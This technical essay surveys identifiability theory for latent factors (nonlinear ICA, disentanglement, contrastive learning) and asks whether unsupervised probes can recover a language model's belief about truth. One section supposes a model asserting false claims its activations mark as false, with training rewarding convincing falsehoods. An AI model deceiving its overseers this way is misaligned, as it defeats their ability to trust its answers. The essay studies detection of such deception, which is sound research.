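# Identifiability theory from contrastive learning and whether a language model's belief about truth can be identified without labels

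## Latent variables, identifiability and the question about truth

A statistical model is identifiable if the distribution of the data it generates is compatible with only one setting of its parameters. The problem of identifiability first came up in factor analysis, which explains many measured quantities by a few unmeasured ones. Statisticians have known for decades that very different unmeasured quantities can produce exactly the same measurements. The same difficulty arises wherever someone tries to recover hidden quantities without seeing their values. A recent example is the question of whether the internal numbers a language model computes while it reads a statement determine, without any labels, whether the model takes that statement to be true.

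Statisticians call the unmeasured quantities behind the data latent variables, or latent factors. In a photograph of a room, the position of the lamp and the angle of the camera are latent factors, and the pixels are the observed data. A mixing function $g$ turns factors $z$ into observations $x$, so that $x = g(z)$. The name comes from signal processing, where each microphone picks up a mixture of several sources, such as voices in a room. An encoder is a learned function $f$ that maps observations to a representation. If learning goes well, $f$ undoes $g$, so that $f(g(z)) = z$. But the learner has only $x$, so it cannot check the result against $g$ or $z$.

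### When data determine a hidden quantity

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, treat a model as a set of distributions $P_\theta$, one for each parameter setting $\theta$. The model is identifiable when

$$P_{\theta_1} = P_{\theta_2} \;\Rightarrow\; \theta_1 = \theta_2 .$$

Their example is a coin. If the only parameter is the probability of heads, an endless run of tosses reveals it, and the model is identifiable. Now suppose a computer simulates the coin by drawing a hidden number from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and printing "heads" if the number is above zero. The chance of heads then depends only on the ratio $\mu/\sigma$. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69 percent of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. No number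 of tosses can distinguish the two pairs of values. A better estimation method wouldn't help, because identifiability is a property of the model and doesn't depend on how it is fitted.

The definition is about parameters, and recovering the latent values takes another step. If there is no noise and the mixing function is invertible, knowing that function is enough to compute the latent values behind each observation. With noise, as Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, even perfect knowledge of the mixing function gives only a probability distribution over those values.

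Strict equality is usually too much to ask. The tosses of the simulated coin do fix the ratio, after all, and for many purposes the ratio may be enough. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, therefore use an equivalence relation $\sim$, a rule that sorts parameter settings into groups whose members count as the same. A model is identifiable up to $\sim$ if

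$$P_{\theta} = P_{\tilde\theta} \;\Rightarrow\; \tilde\theta \sim \theta .$$

The simulated coin is identifiable up to multiplying $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by the same positive number. Any model is identifiable up to a broad enough relation, because a relation that treats all parameter settings as equivalent can't be violated. *ICE-BeeM* (2020) therefore requires the equivalence class to be narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

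Three classes of transformation recur in the theory of latent factors, and a fourth applies to two-valued variables. In the table, $\hat z$ is what the encoder recovers and $z$ is the true latent factors. In the last column, we assume that one of the factors records whether the model believes a statement is true.

| Guarantee | Form | What remains unknown about that factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation and scaling | $\hat z = DPz + c$, with $D$ diagonal and $P$ a reordering | Which coordinate it is, its scale and its sign |
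| Linear identifiability | $\hat z = Az + c$, with $A$ an invertible matrix | Which direction in the representation carries it |
| Block-identifiability | $\hat z_B = h(z_B)$ for a group $B$ of factors, with $h$ invertible | How to separate it from the rest of its group |
| Label swap (two values) | $\hat z = z$ or $\hat z = 1 - z$ | Which of the two classes means "true" |

A smaller class generally requires stronger assumptions, as Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) note in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, a study of methods for interpreting language models. More varied data can also help. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) describes a guarantee that strengthens from identifying whole subspaces to identifying single components as data from more distributions arrive.

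Whether an ambiguity is harmless depends on the goal. In independent component analysis (ICA), the classical method for unmixing signals, nothing in the data fixes the order of the sources. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) gives this as the reason why strict identifiability is impossible there, and *ICE-BeeM* reasonably treats the order as irrelevant. But for someone who wants one particular factor, not knowing the order is most of the problem. If a method perfectly recovered a hundred factors, including truth, there would still be a hundred candidates for truth. Linear identifiability leaves even more candidates. It guarantees that some direction carries the factor, and a person with labels could find that direction by ordinary regression, but without labels nothing distinguishes it from the others.

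Block-identifiability is stronger than linear identifiability in one respect, because the recovered block doesn't depend on variables outside it. Otherwise it seems the weakest of these guarantees, since $h$ can be any invertible function of the block. If the block contains a single variable with values in $\{0,1\}$, however, $h$ can only leave the values unchanged or swap them, so the variable is identified except for one bit, which specifies whether the labels are swapped.

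### Contrastive learning, activations and probes

Contrastive learning trains an encoder without labels by comparing pairs of observations. The observations in a positive pair are related, such as two crops of the same photograph, while those in a negative pair are drawn independently. Training pushes the encoder to place the representations of positive pairs close together and those of negative pairs far apart. Under InfoNCE, the standard contrastive loss, the encoder has to pick out an observation's partner from among many negatives, using only the similarity of their representations. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) that an encoder that minimises this loss can recover the latent factors up to a rotation or reflection and a constant scale. This result is a special case of linear identifiability, and it depends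 on assumptions about how the factors are distributed and how they vary within a positive pair. The method still uses human knowledge, because whoever builds the pairs decides what their two members have in common.

A language model turns text into vectors. At each of its layers it computes one vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), and these vectors are its activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation vector $h$ as input. A linear probe computes

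$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $w$ is a vector of learned weights, $b$ a learned offset and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers normally learn $w$ and $b$ from labeled examples.

With labels this can work very well. Mueller and colleagues generated 382,459 training sentences whose voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain they knew, and trained linear probes on the middle layers of two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Each probe detected its own concept almost perfectly and did no better than chance on unrelated ones, though truth was not among the four concepts tested. They also tried sparse autoencoders, networks that learn without labels to re-express an activation vector as a combination of a few features. These recovered the concepts less well, generally by a substantial margin, and Mueller and colleagues recommend supervised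 methods when the concept is known in advance.

In latent-variable terms, the activation vector is the observation, the latent factors are whatever properties of the text the model represents, and the mixing function is the unknown way the model combines them into one vector. The theory doesn't fit this case perfectly, because the main theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues concerns factors that vary continuously, while truth, on the simplest view, has two values. They also withdrew a claim that their result extends to discrete observations, after they found an error in the proof. That matters less here because activations are real-valued, even though words are discrete, but a two-valued latent variable still requires separate theorems.

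### Identification, optimisation and sample size

An unsupervised probe can fail to recover its target latent variable for different reasons, which discussions often conflate. The data distribution may not determine the variable. The distribution may determine it, but training on the chosen objective may lead to a different solution. Or the distribution and the training objective may both be suitable, but there may be too few examples.

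A simulation by Khemakhem and colleagues shows that a method can do well on its training objective and still fail to recover sources that are identifiable in theory. They used artificial time series in which the statistics of the hidden sources change from one time segment to the next. Under the conditions of their theorem, such changes make the sources identifiable. An older method, time-contrastive learning, trains a classifier to tell which segment an observation came from, on the theory that the classifier must learn the distribution of the sources to do so. Khemakhem and colleagues made the mean of one observed coordinate vary strongly between segments. The classifier could then tell the segment from that coordinate alone, so it reached high accuracy without recovering the sources. Their own method, which fits the probability of the data instead of classifying segments, did not have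 this problem on the same data.

Time-contrastive learning should also succeed in the limit of infinite data and perfect training, but short of that limit, a shortcut was good enough. Trained networks never reach the limit, so *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) works with near-identifiability, which requires agreement only to within a margin $\epsilon$.

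Even when a parameter is identifiable, how well it can be estimated from a finite sample is a separate question. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), a methodological study of decision-making, included one parameter that was identifiable in principle. Changing the design while holding the number of observed choices fixed narrowed that parameter's confidence interval by only about 0.8 percent and did not change its error. For another parameter, doubling one kind of choice cut the error by 27.1 percent, while substituting an equal number of choices of a different kind brought no detectable gain. Neither result could be predicted from an identifiability argument. Even less is known about nonlinear mixing functions, for which Hyvärinen and colleagues (2023) were aware of no analysis of statistical efficiency beyond simulations. *Computational Identifiability* (2026)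 proposes accounting for these limits from the start by recasting identifiability as a finite search with a stated error tolerance and confidence bound.

It makes sense to begin with identification because more data and better optimisers can't help if the data distribution doesn't determine the latent variable. A probe's high score against held-out labels doesn't show that the variable is identifiable, since the probe may have found the right solution among many that satisfy its training objective equally well.

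### Collapse

A loss that rewards an encoder only for giving positive partners the same representation has a trivial solution, which is to map every input to the same point. Such an encoder satisfies the loss perfectly but is useless. This failure is called collapse, and the negatives in contrastive learning are meant to prevent it. With one partner and 99 negatives, a constant encoder gives all 100 candidates the same similarity, so it can only guess, and its InfoNCE loss is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. An encoder that separates partners from negatives even slightly can do better. Zimmermann and colleagues build on an earlier result that splits the loss, in the limit of many negatives, into an alignment term, which pulls partners together, and a uniformity term, which spreads the representations out.

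Requiring a truth probe's outputs to be confident and varied prevents it from collapsing to the same output for every statement, such as "true" or "fifty percent", but does not ensure that it tracks truth. For example, a probe could give values near 1 to the longer half of the statements in a dataset and values near 0 to the shorter half. Its outputs would be confident, varied and evenly balanced, but they would track length instead of truth.

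Length is one of many possible alternatives to truth. For 100 statements, half of them true, there are about $10^{29}$ ways to assign 50 to each of two classes. Only the correct assignment and its label swap separate the true statements from the false ones. Requiring a linear probe may not exclude any of the others. If the activation vectors have at least 100 coordinates and are linearly independent, each assignment has a linear probe that produces it.

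More data would rule out most of these probes, since one that fits 100 statements by accident will usually give unconfident, muddled outputs on new ones. It would not rule out the length probe, because every new statement also has a length, and the probe's outputs would be as confident and varied after a million statements as before. The length probe is therefore a problem of identification, unlike the accidental probes, which are a problem of sample size.

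Repeating the experiment doesn't help much either, because probes can agree with each other without measuring truth. *Position* (2025) distinguishes absolute identifiability, where the learned representation matches the true factors, from relative identifiability, where two trained models match each other. For example, ten probes trained from different random starting points might agree almost perfectly but all measure length.

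To rule out length, an objective has to use a property that truth has and length lacks. Negation is an obvious candidate, because a statement and its negation have opposite truth values but nearly the same length. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from this idea. It is an unsupervised method that trains a probe to give confident, opposite outputs for opposite answers to the same question.

### Why the labels are missing

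The practical motive for identifying a model's beliefs without labels is that human supervision has limits. People train and check language models largely by judging what the models write, which works only as far as the judges can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model claims that a very long program has no hidden flaw, and nobody can check it. The judges can then reward only what looks true to them, so training may favour answers that are convincing but false. If the model's activations still encode its belief that the claim is false, a probe that detects this would be very useful. But an ordinary probe needs labeled examples, and labels are missing for the questions where people need the probe.

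A probe trained on easy questions may fail on hard ones, because the true answer to an easy question is also the answer a competent person would give, so the labels fit both descriptions equally well. Mueller and colleagues note in a footnote that if two concepts are completely correlated in the data, no model can disentangle them without further assumptions, even with supervision. Partial correlation is less damaging. The performance of their labeled probes held steady until the correlation between two concepts in the training data passed 0.5, and then got worse.

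An unsupervised method doesn't use what people know, so it treats questions people can answer the same way as questions they can't. Success on the first kind is therefore some evidence about the second. This evidence is limited because the model itself may handle the two kinds differently. On easy questions, a single feature could represent both what is true and what people would say, but on hard questions the two might differ.

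A more deflationary view is that unsupervised methods mostly succeed when truth has a very simple representation, such as a single direction in activation space, and that a carefully regularised supervised probe would then probably succeed too. On this view, success depends on how simple the representation is, and the absence of labels matters little. That seems right for methods that rely on simplicity alone. It leaves open whether several constraints together, such as those from negation or from how someone chose the statements, could identify truth when simplicity can't.

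Whether a language model's belief about truth can be found without labels can be stated as a question about identifiability. Suppose the activation vector for a statement is $h = g(t, r)$, where $t$ is 1 if the model takes the statement to be true, in one of the several senses of that phrase, and 0 if it doesn't, and $r$ is everything else the model represents about the text. A researcher has the distribution of $h$ over many statements, and perhaps knows how some of them are paired, but has no values of $t$. The question is which assumptions about $t$, $r$, $g$ and the choice of statements guarantee that any two accounts that reproduce this distribution also agree on $t$, up to a label swap.

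## Why unlabeled data alone do not determine latent factors

Methods for recovering latent factors usually assume that the factors are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. This assumption does not determine the factors, even with unlimited data. A simple counterexample uses two factors and a rotation.

### Rotated Gaussians

Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Their joint density is

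$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A plot of many draws is a round cloud, and turning a round cloud changes nothing. So for any angle $\theta$, the variables

$$z_1' = z_1\cos\theta - z_2\sin\theta, \qquad z_2' = z_1\sin\theta + z_2\cos\theta$$

are also independent and standard normal. Now let the observations be $x = Az$ for some invertible matrix $A$. If $R$ is the rotation matrix, then $AR^{-1}$ applied to $z'$ gives exactly the same $x$. Someone who sees only $x$ therefore has no grounds for preferring $z$ to $z'$. If $z_1$ were a model's confidence in a statement and $z_2$ the statement's length, a rotation by 45 degrees would produce two factors that each mix confidence and length equally.

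In linear models this is a peculiarity of Gaussians, and Hyvärinen and colleagues describe how non-Gaussian factors restore identifiability. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that linear mixing leaves only the order and scale of the factors unknown if at most one of them is Gaussian, a result restated in *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022). For example, the values of two independent uniform factors fill a square, which becomes a diamond when rotated by 45 degrees. When one coordinate is at the tip of the diamond, the other has to be near zero, so the rotated variables are not independent and cannot be the original factors.

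### Independent components that are not the sources

This remedy fails when the mixing is nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that if the mixing function can be anything, there are always infinitely many solutions with independent components. Their construction generalises one that Georges Darmois published in the early 1950s. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) retells the proof and compares the method to Gram-Schmidt orthogonalisation, which makes vectors perpendicular one at a time.

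With two observed variables, it works as follows. Replace $x_1$ by its percentile among all values of $x_1$. Then replace $x_2$ by its percentile among only those observations that have the same $x_1$:

$$y_1 = P(X_1 \le x_1), \qquad y_2 = P(X_2 \le x_2 \mid X_1 = x_1).$$

A percentile is always uniform between 0 and 1. Since $y_2$ is uniform whatever the value of $x_1$, it is independent of $x_1$ and therefore of $y_1$. If $x_1$ is height and $x_2$ is weight, $y_2$ is a person's weight percentile among people of the same height. With more variables, each new variable is replaced by its percentile among observations that match on all the earlier variables.

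The components that come out can be quite unlike the sources. Take two independent sources $z_1$ and $z_2$, both uniform between 0 and 1, and let the observations be $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $x_2 = z_2$. When the sum is at most 1, the construction gives

$$y_1 = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2}{2}, \qquad y_2 = \frac{z_2}{z_1 + z_2},$$

and a similar pair of formulas covers larger sums. The sources $(0.2, 0.6)$ become $(0.32, 0.75)$, while $(0.6, 0.2)$ become $(0.32, 0.25)$. So $y_1$ measures the total and $y_2$ the share that comes from $z_2$. They are independent and uniform, exactly like the true sources, and together they determine $x$. Comon's theorem would reject them, because it allows only linear mixing and the map from $y$ to $x$ is curved. Once curved maps are allowed, the data can't decide between the two accounts.

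In the example, $y_1$ depends only on $x_1$, and this is true in general. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the model "seriously unidentifiable" because independence alone would let any observed variable count as one of the hidden components. Starting from $x_2$, or from a combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$, gives another solution. Non-Gaussianity no longer helps either, because a further transformation of each $y_i$ can give it the true source's distribution.

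*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* points out that the construction also works when the true sources are dependent. With unrestricted mixing, finding independent components in data is therefore no evidence that the sources were independent, and the independence assumption has no observable consequences.

### Entangled factors with the same distribution

Machine learning researchers met the same problem under the name of disentanglement. A representation is disentangled if changing one true factor changes only one of its coordinates. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no unsupervised method can guarantee this for arbitrary generative models. Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors with a joint density $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$. For any such factors there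 are infinitely many invertible maps $T$ for which $T(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, and yet

$$\frac{\partial T_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j, \text{ almost everywhere.}$$

Every new factor then depends on every old one.

The proof reduces the general case to rotated Gaussians. Write $F$ for the function that replaces each factor by its percentile, and $\Phi$ for the one that does this to standard normal variables. The map is

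$$T = F^{-1} \circ \Phi \circ A \circ \Phi^{-1} \circ F .$$

The functions apply from right to left. First $F$ makes the factors uniform, then $\Phi^{-1}$ makes them standard normal. The orthogonal matrix $A$, which has no zero entries, mixes them without changing their joint distribution. The last two steps restore the original units. With two uniform factors and a 45-degree rotation, the values $(0.84, 0.50)$ become $(1, 0)$ on the normal scale, then $(0.71, 0.71)$ after the rotation, and finally $(0.76, 0.76)$. The 2023 survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* lists this kind of map, along with the Darmois construction, as a classic counterexample.

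Suppose a method recovers $z$ perfectly. The same observations could have come from the factors $T(z)$ through the mixing function $g \circ T^{-1}$, and in that case the method's output would be completely entangled. Since the method uses only $x$, its output is the same in both cases and must be wrong in one of them. Knowing the exact distribution of the factors in advance wouldn't help, because $T$ leaves it unchanged.

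Hyvärinen and colleagues consider the theorem a slight variation on Darmois's work. Locatello and colleagues cite the earlier work and describe the result as perhaps unsurprising, but they claim that their explicit construction of factors completely entangled with the originals is new.

### Twelve thousand trained models

The theorem leaves open whether existing methods have built-in biases that happen to suit real data. Locatello and colleagues tested six methods that were leading at the time. All were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress each observation into a few latent variables that roughly follow a simple distribution, and to reconstruct the observation from them. They trained each method at six strengths of its extra penalty, with 50 random seeds per setting, on seven sets of simple images, for a total of 12,600 models. They kept the network architecture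 the same throughout and used six measures to score how well each model separated the true factors.

On average, the choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in these scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest was due to the random seed. With a lucky seed, a run with a bad setting could score higher than a run with a good one. The penalties made the sampled latent variables uncorrelated, as intended, but this did not reliably recover the true factors.

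Choosing the good runs afterwards was just as hard. Scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error, did little to distinguish good models from bad ones. Another strategy was to choose hyperparameter settings using labels where they existed, then reuse those settings elsewhere. On the same dataset and measure, but with a new seed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7 percent of trials. This fell to 59.3 percent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 percent when the measure was also different. Tuning an unsupervised truth probe on questions with known answers, then applying it to questions without known answers, relies on the same kind of transfer.

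These results are now mostly of historical interest. The images were toy-like, the methods date from 2018 or earlier, and the range of settings was fixed in advance. They also do not confirm the theorem. If many solutions fit equally well, we would expect the results to depend strongly on the seed, but poor optimisation could also cause this.

### Any split is a valid two-class model

The theorem requires a density for each factor, and a variable with only two values doesn't have one. For a model's belief that a statement is true, a simpler argument leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose activations $h$ come from two classes, "true" and "false", with proportions $\pi$ and $1-\pi$:

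$$p(h) = \pi\, p_1(h) + (1-\pi)\, p_0(h).$$

If nothing restricts $p_1$ and $p_0$, the model can reproduce the data perfectly using any region $S$ of activation space that contains some but not all of the activations. Let $\pi$ be the fraction of activations in $S$, $p_1$ the distribution of those inside $S$, and $p_0$ the distribution of those outside. At every point, one term of the sum is then zero and the other equals $p(h)$.

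For example, suppose the activations form four equal clusters, one each for true long, true short, false long and false short statements. One two-class model groups the true clusters together, another groups the long ones, and a third groups true long statements with false short ones. All three assign the same probability to every dataset, however large. A model that splits the activations by whether the third decimal digit of their first coordinate is odd also assigns the same probabilities. A single unlabeled dataset therefore gives no evidence for one split over another.

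Requiring a linear probe excludes the decimal rule but still allows splits along every direction in activation space. Preferring widely separated splits would narrow the options further, but a split by length or topic could be more widely separated than a split by truth.

Restricting the class distributions, however, makes it possible to rule out a proposed split from the data. If each class must be a single Gaussian, two overlapping classes with different means are identifiable up to a label swap. The four clusters above would show that this assumption is false, since two Gaussians cannot produce four separate clusters. Other restrictions also work without assuming a particular formula for each class, such as requiring the coordinates to be independent within a class or the observations to come in groups known to share a class.

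### What the negative results assume

A better dataset would not avoid these results. An entangled alternative exists for any independent factors with a density and any invertible mixing function, and a wrong split exists for any distribution of activations. However, each result depends on limiting what the researcher may assume.

This argument assumes that the function classes are unrestricted. Replacing the factors $z$ with $T(z)$ requires replacing the mixing function $g$ with $g \circ T^{-1}$, so the argument fails if $g \circ T^{-1}$ is not permitted. In the two-class case, the argument instead assumes that the distribution within each class can take any form.

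The observations are also independent draws from one distribution, so their order carries no information. When order does carry information, it can help identify even Gaussian factors. Suppose $z_1$ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next, while $z_2$ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. After a 45-degree rotation, the two new variables are still independent at any one moment, but each has a correlation of 0.4 with the other's next value. Anyone who knows that the true factors are also independent across time can reject the rotation. In an annotated list of his *Publications*, Hyvärinen says the 1999 result concerns data without temporal structure.

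Finally, the researcher has only $x$, without side information such as when or where each observation arose, or a second observation that shares some of its factors.

Locatello and colleagues leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, since real data may have exploitable structure. They argue that a successful method needs assumptions about both the model and the data. An assumption about the model alone can select a single answer, but ensuring that the answer is correct also requires the right assumption about the data.

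### A mixture prior and piecewise-affine mixing

Kivva, Rajendran and colleagues (2022) showed in *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* that suitable restrictions can make a model identifiable without side information. They assume that $x = g(z) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has a known distribution. The latent vector $z$ follows a Gaussian mixture, meaning that a hidden state $U$ determines which of several Gaussians $z$ is drawn from. The mixing function $g$ is piecewise affine, so it is built from flat pieces, as in a network with ReLU units (which set negative numbers to zero). The number of Gaussians can be unknown, and the factors don't have to be independent.

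If each point in some part of the observed space also has only one possible latent source, and $g$ doesn't squash large regions together, the distribution of $x$ determines the distribution of $z$ up to an affine map (an invertible matrix plus a shift). Roughly, the proof uses the fact that the density of a Gaussian mixture is analytic, so its values on one small region determine it everywhere. On a region where $g$ is affine, the density of $x$ is a stretched and shifted copy of the latent density, which is enough to reconstruct the whole mixture.

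With only one Gaussian, the rotation problem remains, so $g$ is identifiable only up to an orthogonal transformation. A second Gaussian can remove this problem. Suppose two factors are independent within each Gaussian, and both have variance 1 in the first but variances 4 and 9 in the second. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the first Gaussian unchanged but makes the coordinates correlated in the second, so we can rule out that rotation. In general, if the ratio of a factor's variances in the two Gaussians is different for every factor, only the order, scale and shift of the factors remain unknown.

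Neither the assumption that $g$ is piecewise affine nor the assumption that $z$ follows a Gaussian mixture can simply be dropped. If $g$ can be any function, then for every Gaussian mixture there is some $g$ that turns it into the observed data. If $z$ can have any distribution, different piecewise-affine functions can each be matched with a distribution that gives the same $x$. Even under both assumptions, the latent distribution may not be identifiable if $g$ sends different values of $z$ to the same $x$. For example, suppose $g(z) = |z|$ and $z$ is a mixture of three equally likely Gaussians with the same variance, centred at $-2$, $-1$ and $3$. Moving the middle one from $-1$ to $1$ changes the distribution of $z$ but not the distribution of $x$.

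Applied to the four clusters of activations, the theorem could identify four Gaussians, but there are still seven ways to divide four clusters into two classes. Under further conditions, we can also recover the two hidden variables behind the clusters, each with two values. One condition is that each variable directly affects some latent factor that the other doesn't. Truth and length would then be the only candidates, apart from their label swaps. This narrows down an unlimited number of splits, but the theorem doesn't determine which candidate is truth.

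The result is also more fragile than it looks. Kivva and colleagues emphasise that their models can approximate any distribution, which makes them widely applicable. But a ReLU network can also approximate the curved maps that the theorem excludes, so a model with the wrong factors can reproduce the data arbitrarily closely. With a finite sample, it may be impossible to tell that model from the correct one. They leave open how much data would be needed.

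In 50 small simulations by Kivva and colleagues, the true parameters were always the unique best fit. They also trained a model ten times on images of handwritten digits and compared the latent variables across runs. The average correlation was about 0.7 on a strict measure and between 0.91 and 0.94 on a more lenient one. This suggests that the results are stable across runs, but not that the runs found the true factors. Kivva and colleagues also warn that the process that produced the data may not have the same form as the network used to estimate it. For example, a ReLU network can be fitted to activations whose true mixing function isn't piecewise affine.

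### Which routes stay open

Researchers can restrict the mixing function more directly. Hyvärinen and Pajunen's *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) showed that two sources are identifiable up to a rotation if the mixing function preserves angles and some further conditions hold. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gives results for independent sources without auxiliary variables, including one for mixing functions that preserve volume. Such a theorem would help identify a language model's belief about truth only if the model combined its features in the required way.

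Structured priors, such as the Gaussian mixture, restrict the distribution of the latent variables instead. Justifying a two-class model of truth this way would require a reason to expect a particular distribution within each class. Statements differ in topic, grammar and much else, so a single Gaussian per class seems unlikely unless someone selects the statements very carefully.

Side information can make latent sources identifiable even when the mixing function is nearly unrestricted. According to *On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025), data from several environments make nonlinear sources identifiable in general, although the theorems require the environments to differ enough. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* uses a second view of the same sources, which must be sufficiently different from the first because an identical copy would add no information.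 This route seems the most promising for identifying truth because, although researchers can't choose how a trained model mixes its features, they can produce side information by writing a statement's negation or collecting statements from sources that differ in reliability.

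## How contrastive learning recovers latent factors

Side information can be as simple as the time of an observation. Hyvärinen and Morioka (2016) introduced time-contrastive learning in *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA*. The method trains a classifier to tell which segment of a time series an observation came from. The researcher creates the labels by dividing the series into segments, so no one has to annotate the data. They proved that if the distributions of the sources change enough between segments, applying linear ICA to the classifier's learned features recovers each source up to a transformation of that source alone, even if the mixing is nonlinear.

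They presented this as the first rigorous and general identifiability result for nonlinear ICA. In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2019) later wrote that a 2014 proof by other researchers was probably the first. That proof requires every source to have a different autocorrelation. The 2019 paper's method, generalized contrastive learning, replaces the time segment with almost any auxiliary variable, an extra observed quantity $u$ that changes the distribution of the latent factors.

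### Real pairs and shuffled pairs

The auxiliary variable $u$ could be a time index, an experimental condition, the sound that accompanies an image, or the website a statement came from. The researcher makes two datasets, one of real pairs $(x, u)$ and one of shuffled pairs $(x, u^*)$, where $u^*$ comes from a randomly chosen observation. For example, if $x$ is the activation vector for a statement, a real pair matches it with the website where the statement appeared, and a shuffled pair matches it with the website of a randomly chosen statement. A classifier then learns to tell real pairs from shuffled ones, which it can do only by learning how $x$ depends on $u$.

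The classifier's score has to take the form

$$s(x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i\big(f_i(x), u\big),$$

where $f_1, \dots, f_n$ are the outputs of the encoder and the $\psi_i$ are further learned functions. Each term combines $u$ with only one output, so the classifier can't use interactions between outputs.

This form matches the main assumption about the data, which is conditional independence. Once $u$ is fixed, the latent factors have to be independent of each other:

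$$\log p(z \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(z_i, u).$$

The latent factors may still be dependent in the pooled data. The mixing function can be any smooth invertible function with a smooth inverse. If $u$ also affects the factors in enough different ways and the encoder is invertible, an ideal classifier with unlimited data recovers every factor, up to their order and an invertible function of each one.

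The proof starts from a standard fact about classifiers. With unlimited data, the best score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities, which here is $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$. Rewriting both densities in terms of $z$ introduces a factor for how much $g$ stretches space, but the same factor appears in both and cancels. What remains is

$$\sum_i \psi_i\big(f_i(x), u\big) = \sum_i q_i(z_i, u) - \log p(z).$$

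Now write $y = f(x)$ for the encoder's output and $z = v(y)$ for the true factors as functions of that output. The aim is to show that each $v_i$ depends on only one coordinate of $y$. Differentiate both sides with respect to two different coordinates, $y_j$ and $y_k$. The left side vanishes, because each of its terms contains only one coordinate. The right side becomes

$$\sum_i \left[ q_i''(z_i,u)\, \frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + q_i'(z_i,u)\, \frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j \partial y_k} \right] - c_{jk}(y) = 0,$$

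where the primes stand for derivatives with respect to $z_i$ and $c_{jk}$ doesn't depend on $u$. Subtracting the equation for one value of $u$ from the equation for another removes $c_{jk}$. That leaves linear equations in $2n$ unknowns, namely the $n$ products of first derivatives and the $n$ second derivatives. With $2n$ linearly independent equations, every unknown must be zero. No true factor can then depend on two of the encoder's outputs, since the product of its derivatives would not be zero.

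Hyvärinen and colleagues call the requirement of $2n$ independent equations the assumption of variability. Meeting it takes at least $2n+1$ values of $u$, because one value serves as the baseline. Two factors therefore need at least five websites, and a hundred need at least 201. The sites must also differ in ways that make the equations independent, so adding near-copies of the same site doesn't help.

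Conditional independence is at least as hard to satisfy. Suppose a website is accurate about politics but not about medicine. Among statements from that site, truth and topic are dependent, so the theorem doesn't apply. Computing $u$ from $x$ doesn't solve the problem. If $u$ were the sum of two sources, for example, knowing $u$ and one source would reveal the other, so they could not be independent given $u$.

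### Two sources in two segments

A linear example shows why changes in distribution help. Two independent Gaussian sources, $z_1$ and $z_2$, have mean zero. Their variances are 1 and 4 in the first segment, and 4 and 1 in the second. The observations are $x_1 = z_1 + z_2$ and $x_2 = z_2$, but the researcher knows only that the mixing is linear. The researcher can't recover the sources from one segment alone, because independent Gaussians scaled to equal variance have the same distribution after any rotation.

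With both segments, the researcher can compare variances. Every linear combination of the observations equals $a z_1 + b z_2$ for some $a$ and $b$, and the ratio of its variance in the first segment to its variance in the second is

$$\frac{a^2 + 4b^2}{4a^2 + b^2}.$$

This ratio lies between $1/4$ and $4$. It reaches $1/4$ only when $b = 0$ and $4$ only when $a = 0$, so only the pure sources have the extreme ratios. The variance of $x_1$ is 5 in both segments, a ratio of 1, so $x_1$ is a mixture. The variance of $x_1 - x_2$ rises from 1 to 4 and that of $x_2$ falls from 4 to 1, so these two are the sources. If we fix the scale by convention, only their order and signs remain unknown.

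The variances must change by different factors between segments. If they went from $(1, 4)$ to $(2, 8)$, the ratio of the first segment's variance to the second's would be $1/2$ for every combination, and the second segment would add no information.

Two segments are enough here because the mixing is linear. With nonlinear mixing, Gaussian sources of this kind fail the assumption of variability however many segments there are. For a Gaussian with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the first and second derivatives of the log-density are $-z/\sigma^2$ and $-1/\sigma^2$. Changing the variance multiplies both by the same number, so each source supplies one independent direction instead of two. Hyvärinen and colleagues proved that the assumption also fails for every exponential family of order one, in which $u$ acts on each factor through a single number.

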